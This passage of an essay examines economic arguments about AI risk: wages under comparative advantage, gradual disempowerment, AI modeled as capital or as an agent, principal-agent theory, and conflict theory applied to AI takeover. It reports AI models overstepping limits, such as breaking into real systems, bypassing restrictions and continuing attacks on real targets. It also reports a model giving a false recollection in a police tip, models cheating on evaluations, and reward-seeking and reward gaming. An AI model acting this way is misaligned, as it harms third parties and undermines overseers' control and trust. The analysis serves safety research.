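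AI systems can also cause harm inside the organizations that build and test them, before any customer uses them. During the summer of 2026, according to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In a routine test at AISI, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that running a test is a form of deployment, but none of their speed limits slows this form down. A laboratory can use a new model on its own code the day the model is ready.

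### Why GDP is a poor gauge of danger

GDP is the market value of the goods and services an economy produces for final use. It is a reasonable guide to how much people are paying for AI, but we can learn little from it about the worst thing a single system could do. A model that a company keeps for its own research earns nothing directly, and a break-in that costs $50 in computing is too small to notice in the national accounts. After an attack, the money that victims spend on repairs can even raise GDP.

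Nuclear weapons are an extreme example. Nobody could have learned from growth figures that one bomber could now destroy a city. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over several years, less than 1% of American GDP in 1945 alone. In 1946, the first full year of the nuclear age, GDP fell sharply because the war had ended.

Because of the Baumol effect, AI could become extraordinarily good at something and still have little visible effect on total output. Moll and Imas could therefore be right that growth will stay below 10%, even if the systems in laboratories become far more dangerous.

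Ordinary economic growth is only weak evidence that no dangerous AI exists. Suppose, for illustration, that growth would look ordinary in 95% of the worlds without a dangerous AI and in 85% of the worlds where one existed but few firms used it. Ordinary growth then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.95, or about 0.9. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought there was a 10% chance that such a system existed should lower that estimate only to about 9%. Growth of 20% would be more informative, since it is hard to explain without very powerful AI.

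Measures of what AI can do unaided are more useful. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. To judge the danger, we also need to know how many people have access to AI with these abilities and how quickly its likely targets can fix their weaknesses.

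### When slow adoption buys time

Slow adoption can still give people time to find and correct faults before much depends on the technology. A recent example is OpenAI's response after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It also held back certain larger training runs until it had set stricter security requirements, and restarted the biggest of these on August 28. This was far quicker than the half century it took to get a boiler code, although the company acted only after the harm had happened.

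Whether time helps depends on who gets the dangerous ability and when. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the lag stayed the same for the models that broke into Zero Energy, anyone could download a model with that ability by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that the lag does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability, so it could well take longer.

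A delay before attackers get a new AI capability gives defenders time to fix many software flaws. According to Martin, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and AI is helping people find and repair flaws faster than ever. But a repair protects only those who install it. A company that updates its systems every month would benefit from a six-month lag, while one that takes a year would not. The delay therefore helps if defenders adopt repairs quickly, and an economy that is slow to adopt everything may not do so.

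Kapoor and Narayanan now put more weight on the need for institutional reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani write that slowing change can buy valuable time but that institutions need serious reforms. This is much less reassuring than trusting institutions to adapt on their own. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense.

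Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, holds that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI begins to improve itself. Kapoor and his colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace, but its estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so both findings can be true. If AI learns to do open-ended research too, there will be less time between discovering a fault and facing a much more capable system, even if law firms and hospitals adopt AI slowly.

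Finally, slow adoption only helps with faults that appear early. Many do. AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and its testers could report this before most businesses had used the models for anything important. A misaligned system that behaved well until it controlled something valuable would be harder to catch. Its good safety record over years of gradual adoption would lead people to trust it with more.

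## Does comparative advantage protect human workers?

AI may eventually do every job better than people can, even if it spreads slowly. Many economists expect that people would still earn a living then, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. The theory is two centuries old and correct, but it implies less about wages than people often assume.

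### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The economist David Ricardo published the classic example of comparative advantage in 1817, in which Portugal needs fewer workers than England to make either cloth or wine.

| | Workers who make one load of cloth in a year | Workers who make one load of wine in a year |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

If each country makes one load of cloth and one of wine, England employs 220 workers and Portugal 170. If England instead puts all its workers into cloth and Portugal puts all its workers into wine, England makes 2.2 loads of cloth and Portugal makes 2.125 loads of wine, so there is more of both. If they then swap one load of cloth for one load of wine, England has 1.2 loads of cloth and one of wine, while Portugal has one of cloth and 1.125 of wine. Both countries gain, even though Portugal is better at making cloth than England.

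This works because of opportunity cost, the value of what a producer gives up. The 90 Portuguese workers who make a load of cloth could make 1.125 loads of wine instead. The 100 English workers who make the same amount of cloth could make only 0.83 loads of wine, so England gives up less wine for each load of cloth.

### Smith's argument about jobs

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies this reasoning to an AI that is better than people at everything. He imagines that one gigaflop of computing power can either conduct a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or do electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus the value of the doctor's other work, which is less than $200. The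 patient should therefore see the human, even though an appointment with the AI is worth five times as much.

Smith thinks such jobs might pay very well. If income per person reached $10 million a year, people would hardly notice paying $2,000 for an appointment. But he never said this was guaranteed, and in a 2026 repost of the essay he complained that most readers had missed his main condition, that something must limit the amount of AI without also limiting people. He gives two examples, a shortage of computing power and legal limits on the land and energy that data centers can use. He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. Even then, he worries about rapid change. Medicine might go from a human job to an AI job and back within ten years, and by then the medical schools would have declined.

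The argument is strongest when AI can do only part of a job. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* uses the example of radiologists. Software now reads chest X-rays better than they do, but a radiologist still talks to the patient and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment. Smith's claim is much bolder, because the AI he describes could do those tasks better too.

### The wage ceiling

Comparative advantage determines who does which work, but pay depends mostly on how much a worker produces. When England and Portugal swap one load for one load, an English worker earns a hundredth of a load a year and a Portuguese worker earns an eightieth, so the English wage is four-fifths of the Portuguese one. If the English were a hundred times less productive at both goods, England's opportunity costs would be the same, and it would still gain from exporting cloth. But an English worker would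 earn about a hundredth as much as before, and might starve.

*Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same criticism of forecasts about AI. Some human labor will stay valuable in some arrangement, but this leaves open how many jobs there will be and what they will pay.

The price of the AI alternative sets an upper limit on pay:

highest wage for an hour = price of computing power × computing power that does the same work

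If the computing that replaces an hour of labor costs 10 cents, no employer will pay more than 10 cents for the hour. Someone who worked ten hours a day would earn at most $1, a third of the World Bank's $3-a-day line for extreme poverty. Byrnes guessed that AGI would cost even less than 10 cents an hour.

Smith's own example has such a ceiling. His AI doctor is five times as good as the human, so a fifth of a gigaflop does as much as an hour of her work. When a gigaflop costs $2,000, that fifth costs $400, so she keeps her job at $200. If the price of a gigaflop fell to 50 cents, that fifth would cost 10 cents. The $2,000 engineering project wouldn't keep the price up, because once data centers had enough computing power for every project that valuable, they would sell the next unit for less valuable work, and the price would fall for everyone.

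Smith replies that the opportunity cost of AI rises without limit, because the more AI there is, the richer society becomes and the more uses it finds for AI. That might happen, but it doesn't follow from comparative advantage. It requires valuable uses for computing power to grow faster than its supply.

Even a wage of 10 cents isn't certain. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common comparison in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. In the hopeful version, an AI could still gain from some exchange with us. But people don't hire ants, partly because we can't tell them what we want. A company wouldn't hire a person at any wage if instructing them and checking the results cost 15 cents an hour.

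### Restrepo's model

Ten cents an hour sounds like destitution, but AI that cheap would also make many other things cheap, so a small wage might buy a great deal. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, examines how these effects balance out. He defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, and he assumes that computing power grows without limit. Eventually computers can do everything the economy needs in order to keep growing, such as producing energy and delivering goods. In the simplest version of the model, output is then

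output = A × (computing power + computing equivalent of all human labor)

where A is the output from one more unit of computing power. A worker earns A times the computing power that would replace her in the most computationally demanding work she can do. In other words, her wage is exactly at the ceiling.

Ricardo's countries each specialize, but Restrepo explains that when one side is much larger, it normally does every kind of essential work instead of leaving some to the other, as AI would with people. If England were tiny, it could not make enough cloth for Portugal, so the Portuguese would make cloth too. Cloth would then sell for what it costs Portugal to make, 1.125 loads of wine. An English worker would earn nine-tenths of a Portuguese wage, because she saves Portugal nine-tenths of a worker. This is the best deal England can get, and its wages still depend on how cheaply Portugal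 could do the work itself.

Restrepo's results partly contradict Smith. As computing power becomes abundant, its value falls toward a fixed level instead of rising forever. It rises forever only in a second version of the model, where AI also does research and so raises the productivity of everything, including people. Restrepo also assumes that the computing power needed to match a person eventually stops falling. If programmers kept finding ways to do the same work with less computing power, wages would keep falling.

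Workers' share of total income shrinks toward zero in either version. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. By those estimates, computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so the scarcity Smith describes is real for now, although software may not need to imitate a brain to do the same work. In the long run, computing capacity might reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and people would then earn far less than a trillionth of all income.

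A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them there would raise total output. But total output in a competitive market is already as large as it can be, so their wages outside must be at least as high as their old ones.

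This argument has two weaknesses. First, people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for the land, energy and materials they need. Restrepo admits this, but expects AI to help expand the supply of these resources. Second, the argument compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power, although workers today already benefit from a good deal of automation. For this reason, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

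The speed of the change depends on what is scarce. If computing power is the limit, as Smith assumes, total wages rise smoothly in Restrepo's model. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is which tasks AI can do, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that needed it. Thompson and colleagues give some reasons to expect computing power to be scarce. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The specialized chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits.

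### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Smith and Restrepo are mainly interested in where wages end up, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate the path wages take. In their model, work is divided into small tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

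| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, forever | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows by 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

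Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in machines. Automation lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks, while investment raises them because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. If automation gets too far ahead, there isn't enough human-only work to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines directly. Because workers in the model are interchangeable, everyone's pay then falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Wages can therefore fall even if some tasks always need people, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out in a summary of the model.

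The wage "collapse" that Korinek and Suh describe is, under their parameters, a drop of nearly two-thirds from the starting level, so someone earning $60,000 a year would end up earning about $21,000. Wages then stay at that level while output grows by 18% a year. The size of the drop is not a forecast, because it depends on an assumption about how much work one unit of capital can do.

Other versions of the model make the outlook for wages better or worse. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up research, wages can rise explosively along with output. Korinek and Suh think both effects are realistic but don't combine them in one model, so their work doesn't settle which would be larger. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers can earn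 more and more while everyone else's pay collapses.

### Horses, land and sunlight

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, warned in the 1980s that what had happened to horses might happen to people. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Smith explains that stables took up city land and horses took up people's time, and both had become more valuable in other uses.

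People and AI would compete mainly for energy and land. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but the average American uses roughly a hundred times as much energy, including heating, transport and manufacturing. Smith accepts that AI's owners could bid up energy prices until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or even food. His precedents include late nineteenth-century India, where growing crops for sale may have worsened a famine that killed millions.

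Smith thinks this won't happen for two reasons. The first is that chips are hard to make, so chip supply may limit AI long before it uses up the energy people need. His evidence is Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But each new factory also produces far more computing power than the last, so computing has become cheaper. His better reason is that governments would step in before people starved, and he now favors laws that stop data centers from taking too much land and energy. But if people need such laws, politics is protecting them rather than comparative advantage.

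Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about AI, makes a more basic objection. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* responds to people who think a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. For an AI that could capture all of it, sparing Earth's share would be like the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving someone $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI likewise wouldn't spare Earth's sunlight just because the share is small.

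People might hope to pay for the sunlight by working. Yudkowsky replies that Ricardo's argument compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with taking what the other side has. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his example of Europeans in the Americas. The Europeans could have traded with Native Americans for their labor, but that labor was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the Native Americans' land.

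Suppose a plot of land feeds a person whose work is worth $1 a day to an AI company, and solar panels on the same plot would earn $50 a day. The company would gain at most $1 a day by trading with the person, but $50 a day by taking the plot. If the person rents the plot, the landlord can legally evict them. If the person owns it and the courts protect that ownership, the person can lease it to the company and live on the rent. The comparison with horses is therefore weakest for people who own property, because horses didn't own their pastures.

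Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the AI being able to take what it wants and not caring about people, as a passage quoted in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* makes explicit. The second condition is important because the AI would give up very little by sparing Earth, so even a slight concern for people could be enough. But his point about Ricardo holds either way. Gains from trade give nobody a reason to keep a trading partner alive if the partner's resources are worth more than the trade.

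### Other ways to earn a living

The wage ceiling applies only where buyers accept a machine as a substitute, and Thompson and colleagues note that sports fans do not. Even a slight preference for human service could support many people. If output rose a hundredfold and buyers spent 1% of it on services that only people can provide, that spending would equal the economy's entire output today.

Restrepo doubts that the preference would be so strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". He thinks AI with enough computing power can make up for that lack in any job. He is probably right about medicine and wrong about sports, and nobody knows how much of future spending would resemble each. Korinek and Suh add that society might want to keep its priests and judges human, but people may eventually be unable to tell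 a robot priest from a human one, and AI judges may be so much fairer that human ones become hard to justify.

People can also live on what they own, as many retirees do. In the baseline AGI scenario, $1,000 of shares that grew with the economy at 18% a year would be worth about $143,000 after 30 years. Small savings would be enough if people had them at the start and could hold on to them, but many can't. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, and the poorer half own about 1%.

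Governments could make up the difference. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Korinek and Suh consider slowing automation instead. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start slowing automation in year 14. Wages would then keep rising, but society would eventually give up almost all of its potential output. Redistribution would be far cheaper, since in an economy a hundred times as large, a 1% tax would raise as much as today's entire output.

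Keeping everyone comfortable would therefore cost very little in a rich, automated economy, but it is less clear why the people or systems that control it would keep paying.

### When nobody needs people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on people. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which is partly why they built schools and extended the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies need people both as staff and as customers. If AI could do the work and the policing, people could still vote, but they would lose much of their power to make governments respect the result.

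Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder case, people stay rich but have less and less say in how the economy and the state develop. In the more severe case, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Either could be an AI catastrophe if it lasted, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

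They also think that redistribution, the obvious remedy, would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. If everyone lived on payments from the state, people would depend on its goodwill, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare this future to countries that depend on oil. A government with oil revenue can neglect its people's education and health and still be rich. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would be tempted to do the same, and Drago and Laine expect the temptation to be stronger because AI could also replace soldiers and officials. They accept that parents will always want human teachers, but doubt that anyone powerful would have a reason to fund the schools. They also quote Matthew Barnett's estimate that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence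 by 2045, and about a two-in-three chance by 2125.

Their own evidence shows that oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he began spending heavily on public services, so he had a strong reason to win people over.

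That explanation is only partly reassuring. It means people can obtain a share of wealth they did nothing to produce, as long as they can threaten whoever controls it. But AI surveillance and automated police could remove their ability to do so. Norway is a more hopeful case. Its people live very well, and Drago and Laine put oil at about 30% of its government's revenue. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil.

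Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet they receive generous public support in many democracies because they vote. Political rights can therefore protect people whose labor has no market value, but those rights might not survive if hardly anyone's labor had value. Today's pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

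*Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which each loss of influence leads to the next, for leaving out resistance. People who expect to lose their livelihoods would surely strike and form mass movements, and public opinion can change suddenly. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but not much reason to expect safety, since the paper also predicts that the most serious disruption may come from social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

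*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises other doubts. It suggests that people could deal with these problems as they appear, and that handing decisions to AI might be good if the AI shared our aims, because people are often selfish and incompetent. It roughly guesses that such scenarios are a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or from a few people seizing extreme power. This guess is a weaker objection to *The Intelligence Curse*, much of which is about power concentrating in a few hands.

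People can deal with the problems as they appear only if they notice them early enough. A strike works while the employer still needs the strikers, and Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario is worrying because wages rise for the first several years before they collapse. Workers would have the most bargaining power during those years, when rising wages gave them little obvious reason to use it.

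## Is AI a tool, a form of capital or an agent?

In the models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh, AI is machinery or computing power that somebody owns. It can push wages down, but it has no goals of its own. Most growth economics represents AI this way, which is convenient for studying wages and output but rules out an AI takeover by assumption.

### Three places to put AI

A simple growth model has three places where AI could go:

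Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is total factor productivity. With these exponents, capital receives a third of income and labor two-thirds, roughly as in rich countries. Suppose AI doubles one of the three inputs and the other two stay the same.

| What AI counts as | Output | Wage per worker | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity (A doubles) | Up 100% | Up 100% | Up 100% |
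| More capital (K doubles) | Up 26% | Up 26% | Down 37% |
| Extra labor (L doubles) | Up 59% | Down 21% | Up 59% |

An economist who treats AI as capital will expect wages to rise, while one who treats it as labor will expect them to fall. Each way of modeling AI leaves something out. When AI is modeled as productivity, it helps every worker and replaces nobody. When it is modeled as capital, it needs people to run it, so more of it makes workers more valuable. Modeling AI as labor allows it to replace people, but workers in these models earn and spend their own wages, while an AI's earnings go to its owner. Task-based models, such as the one by Jones and Tonetti, are more realistic because machines take over the work piece by piece, but AI is still a kind of capital in them.

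None of these variables has aims. The only actors with preferences are households, along with firms that make profits for their owners, and people receive everything the economy produces:

Y = wage × L + return on capital × K

In a growth model, if productivity (A) becomes a million times larger, people become a million times richer. No values of A, capital (K) and labor (L) can produce a takeover, because the model contains nothing that could want one. An economist can add a chance of extinction, as Jones does, but that chance is then an assumption, not a result. So the absence of catastrophe from a growth model is not evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

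In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that AI could transform the geopolitical balance of power and "practically anything else", but they confine their survey to output growth, wages and labor's share of income. That scope is reasonable as long as readers don't assume it covers everything AI might do.

### What the words assume

Byrnes, whose trilemma about growth relies on AGI being both labor and a product, thinks the words "labor" and "capital" cause confusion. They nominally distinguish humans from everything else, but economists also learn to associate capital with other properties. A machine sits idle until somebody decides how to use it, companies need years to reorganize around it, and it doesn't start a business or join a coup. AGI as Byrnes defines it would count as capital because it isn't human, but it would have none of those properties.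 He compares it to a skilled immigrant, who finds a job or founds a company without waiting for anyone to redesign the economy.

He complains that people who have seen films about robots ask sensible questions, such as what the machines will want and who will have the weapons, and that some stop asking after a few economics courses because they have learned to think of AI as equipment. That may be unfair to many economists, but the point about the words doesn't depend on whether the complaint is fair.

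Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, divide production differently. In their framework all production requires physical action and instructions for that action:

output = F(hardware, software)

Hardware is human muscle plus machines, and software is human thinking plus computer programs. Production requires both hardware and software, but people and machines can replace one another within each category. The textbook model with capital and labor is the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking.

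Suppose a farm has 100 tractors and 100 drivers, and its output equals the smaller of its hardware (the tractors) and its software (whoever or whatever drives them). Another 100 tractors would add no output without more drivers, so drivers would become more valuable. If a program learns to drive, the farm can copy it onto all 200 tractors at almost no cost. Output would then double, and the farm would no longer need the drivers. An accountant would record both the new tractors and the program as capital, though they have opposite effects on the drivers.

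Growiec and colleagues call replacing human muscle "mechanization" and replacing human thinking "automation". They consider it "false comfort" to cite the Industrial Revolution as proof that new jobs always appear, because it was mostly mechanization, so displaced workers could move into jobs that required thought. They expect AI to eventually take over thinking too and speed up growth about tenfold. Their forecast leaves out energy and raw materials, which they treat as too abundant to become bottlenecks.

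Their split improves the economics of automation, but it still leaves out the AI's aims. They describe production as "purposefully initiated" action without asking whose purpose it is. That question becomes important once programs, rather than people, supply nearly all the instructions. Growiec acknowledges the gap in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, where he says his forecasts for jobs and income apply only if misaligned AI doesn't cause an existential disaster first.

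### Why economists model AI as a tool

Economists have a good defense for leaving an AI's aims out of their models. Every model omits something, and they doubt that an AI will have aims that matter, just as a bank doesn't worry that its accounting software will keep the money. If AI does what its owner asks, its spending reflects the owner's wishes, and a model can treat it as the owner's property without losing anything.

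Some economists also recognize that the categories fit badly. In *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) writes that the economics of AI is not well defined as more labor, more capital or higher productivity, "though it is some of each". Byrnes's criticism of the vocabulary therefore does not apply to him. But Cowen also argues that much of an AI's extra intelligence will be wasted when it works with people, because they are too slow to use it. He makes an exception for specialized calculations that need no human partner. If an AI could run a company by itself, that exception would extend to most of the economy.

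It is reasonable to doubt that AI systems will have independent aims, but this is a claim about how they turn out when companies train them, and economic theory provides no evidence for it. An economist who holds this view is siding with one group of AI researchers against another. Byrnes does not object to economists who say this openly, only to those who reject AGI because its consequences would look unlike any economy they have studied.

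### Hiring an agent

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, whose interests differ from the principal's and whose actions are hard to observe. Ideally, a contract would specify the reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation or verify every action.

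*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to AI. Developers often train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. The formula is like a contract, and it is incomplete for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, the system scored more by circling endlessly through the same targets. The paper concludes that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should plan for them as contract designers do.

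Some of the economists' results apply directly to AI. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers for test scores gets more test preparation and less of everything else, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may become worse at letting other drivers merge. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from the practical ability to do so. A developer may have the right to switch an AI off but depend on the AI's reports to know when it should.

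Other remedies for incomplete contracts don't carry over to AI. One standard remedy is to sell the business to the agent, who then has an incentive to run it well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the equivalent for AI is to give the system the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write down.

Human contracts also rely on a great deal that is not written in them. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if her contract pays only for boxes, because she knows she could lose her job, be sued or feel ashamed if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI will need some way to consult human norms and laws, as the worker does. Even if it could, it might not be deterred from breaking them. Courts and reputation deter people partly because people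 can't overpower the courts. Principal-agent theory normally takes this for granted, but it wouldn't be true of a sufficiently capable AI.

### Do today's systems behave like agents?

Some evidence now comes from systems in use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the form was a tip to a police department about a homicide, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description.

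Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. They deserve attention because they resemble the robot and the vase. In most of them, a model working on a task met an obstacle that a sensible employee would have respected, and went around it. Ordinary tools break or do the wrong thing, but they don't look for another route when someone blocks the first.

The cases don't show that Claude has ambitions of its own. Anthropic also assessed more serious incidents, in which models attacked real systems during security tests, and found that the models were always trying to solve the exercises it had set. They didn't hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and sometimes they tried to stop. But one model kept attacking after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. The models' behavior looks more like that of an overzealous contractor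 than a conspirator. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, so its reassuring findings deserve some caution.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, looked for an aim that nobody had intended a model to have. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that optimizes for whatever it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for a good grade and a model that aims to help will usually do the same thing. For example, if researchers teach a model that the grader prefers a certain style of code and it adopts that style, it may have inferred that users like the style too.

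The researchers therefore trained the model further on invented documents that taught it that the grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and then observed which it followed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom would predict, since the grade is the part of the job that training measures.

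The result comes from one training run, and safety training might change it. A preference for good grades is also very different from a plan to take over. But the result undermines the assumption that an AI has only the aims its owner gives it, because training strengthened a tendency that OpenAI didn't want. A model like this is an agent in the economist's sense, whether or not it has anything like human desires.

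### Producing or taking

Principal-agent theory covers an agent that cheats within a relationship, and the theory of conflict covers one strong enough to end it. Jack Hirshleifer of UCLA spent much of his career on the theory of conflict. His *The Dark Side of the Force* describes two ways to make a living: producing things and trading them, or taking what others have produced. Both involve scarce resources and rational choice, so both belong to economics. Yet the words "crime", "war" and "politics" don't appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, the textbook that shaped the field. Hirshleifer's *Theorizing about conflict* calls exchange and conflict "two coequal branches" of economic analysis. The study of conflict has remained much the smaller branch, and *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, by Skaperdas and Vaidya, still argues that economists pay it too little attention.

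Byrnes, like Yudkowsky, complains that arguments for trade rarely compare it with killing the other side and taking its property.

Suppose two sides each own resources worth 100. If they trade, each gains 10 and ends up with 110. If they fight, the fighting destroys a quarter of the total and the winner takes the remaining 150. A side whose chance of winning is p expects 150 × p from a fight, so fighting pays when

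150 × p > 110, which means p > 73%

Two evenly matched sides trade, because each gets 110 from trading and expects only 75 from fighting. A side with a 95% chance of winning expects 142.5 from fighting, so it does better by attacking, even though the total falls from 220 to 150. In models of conflict, a side's chance of winning often equals its share of total force. In that case, a side does better by attacking once it is more than 2.75 times as strong as the other.

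The weaker side might still avoid the fight by making concessions. Peace produces 220, and the stronger side needs at least 142.5 to be satisfied, so the weaker side could keep up to 77.5, far more than the 7.5 it can expect from fighting. This is what Hirshleifer means when he says that all bargains take place in the shadow of possible conflict. The weaker side is protected because fighting is destructive and trading with it is valuable. A very capable AI could weaken both protections. If it were certain to win, would destroy only 2 of the 200 by fighting, and gained nothing from trading with people, then people could keep at most 2.

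A settlement also has to last, which is difficult when one side grows stronger every year, because that side can keep demanding better terms and can't convincingly promise not to. The weaker side then has a reason to act while it still can, which gives the stronger side a reason to hide its growing strength. More weapons can make war either more or less likely. *The Costs of Conflict* explains that an armed peace is expensive, which encourages fighting, but more destructive weapons make fighting less attractive.

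The calculation explains why textbooks can usually ignore theft. Police and courts keep a thief's chance of success low, so most people do better by working. An AI would also do better by working if it couldn't defeat human institutions, or if many other AI systems kept it in check. Whether conflict theory predicts a takeover depends on how strong the AI is, how much damage a fight would do and what the AI gains from people, all of which have to be estimated.

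### Would an AI fear its own creations?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) uses a model of this kind to argue that an AI might restrain itself. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns all available resources into them. Gans places this AI in a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything.

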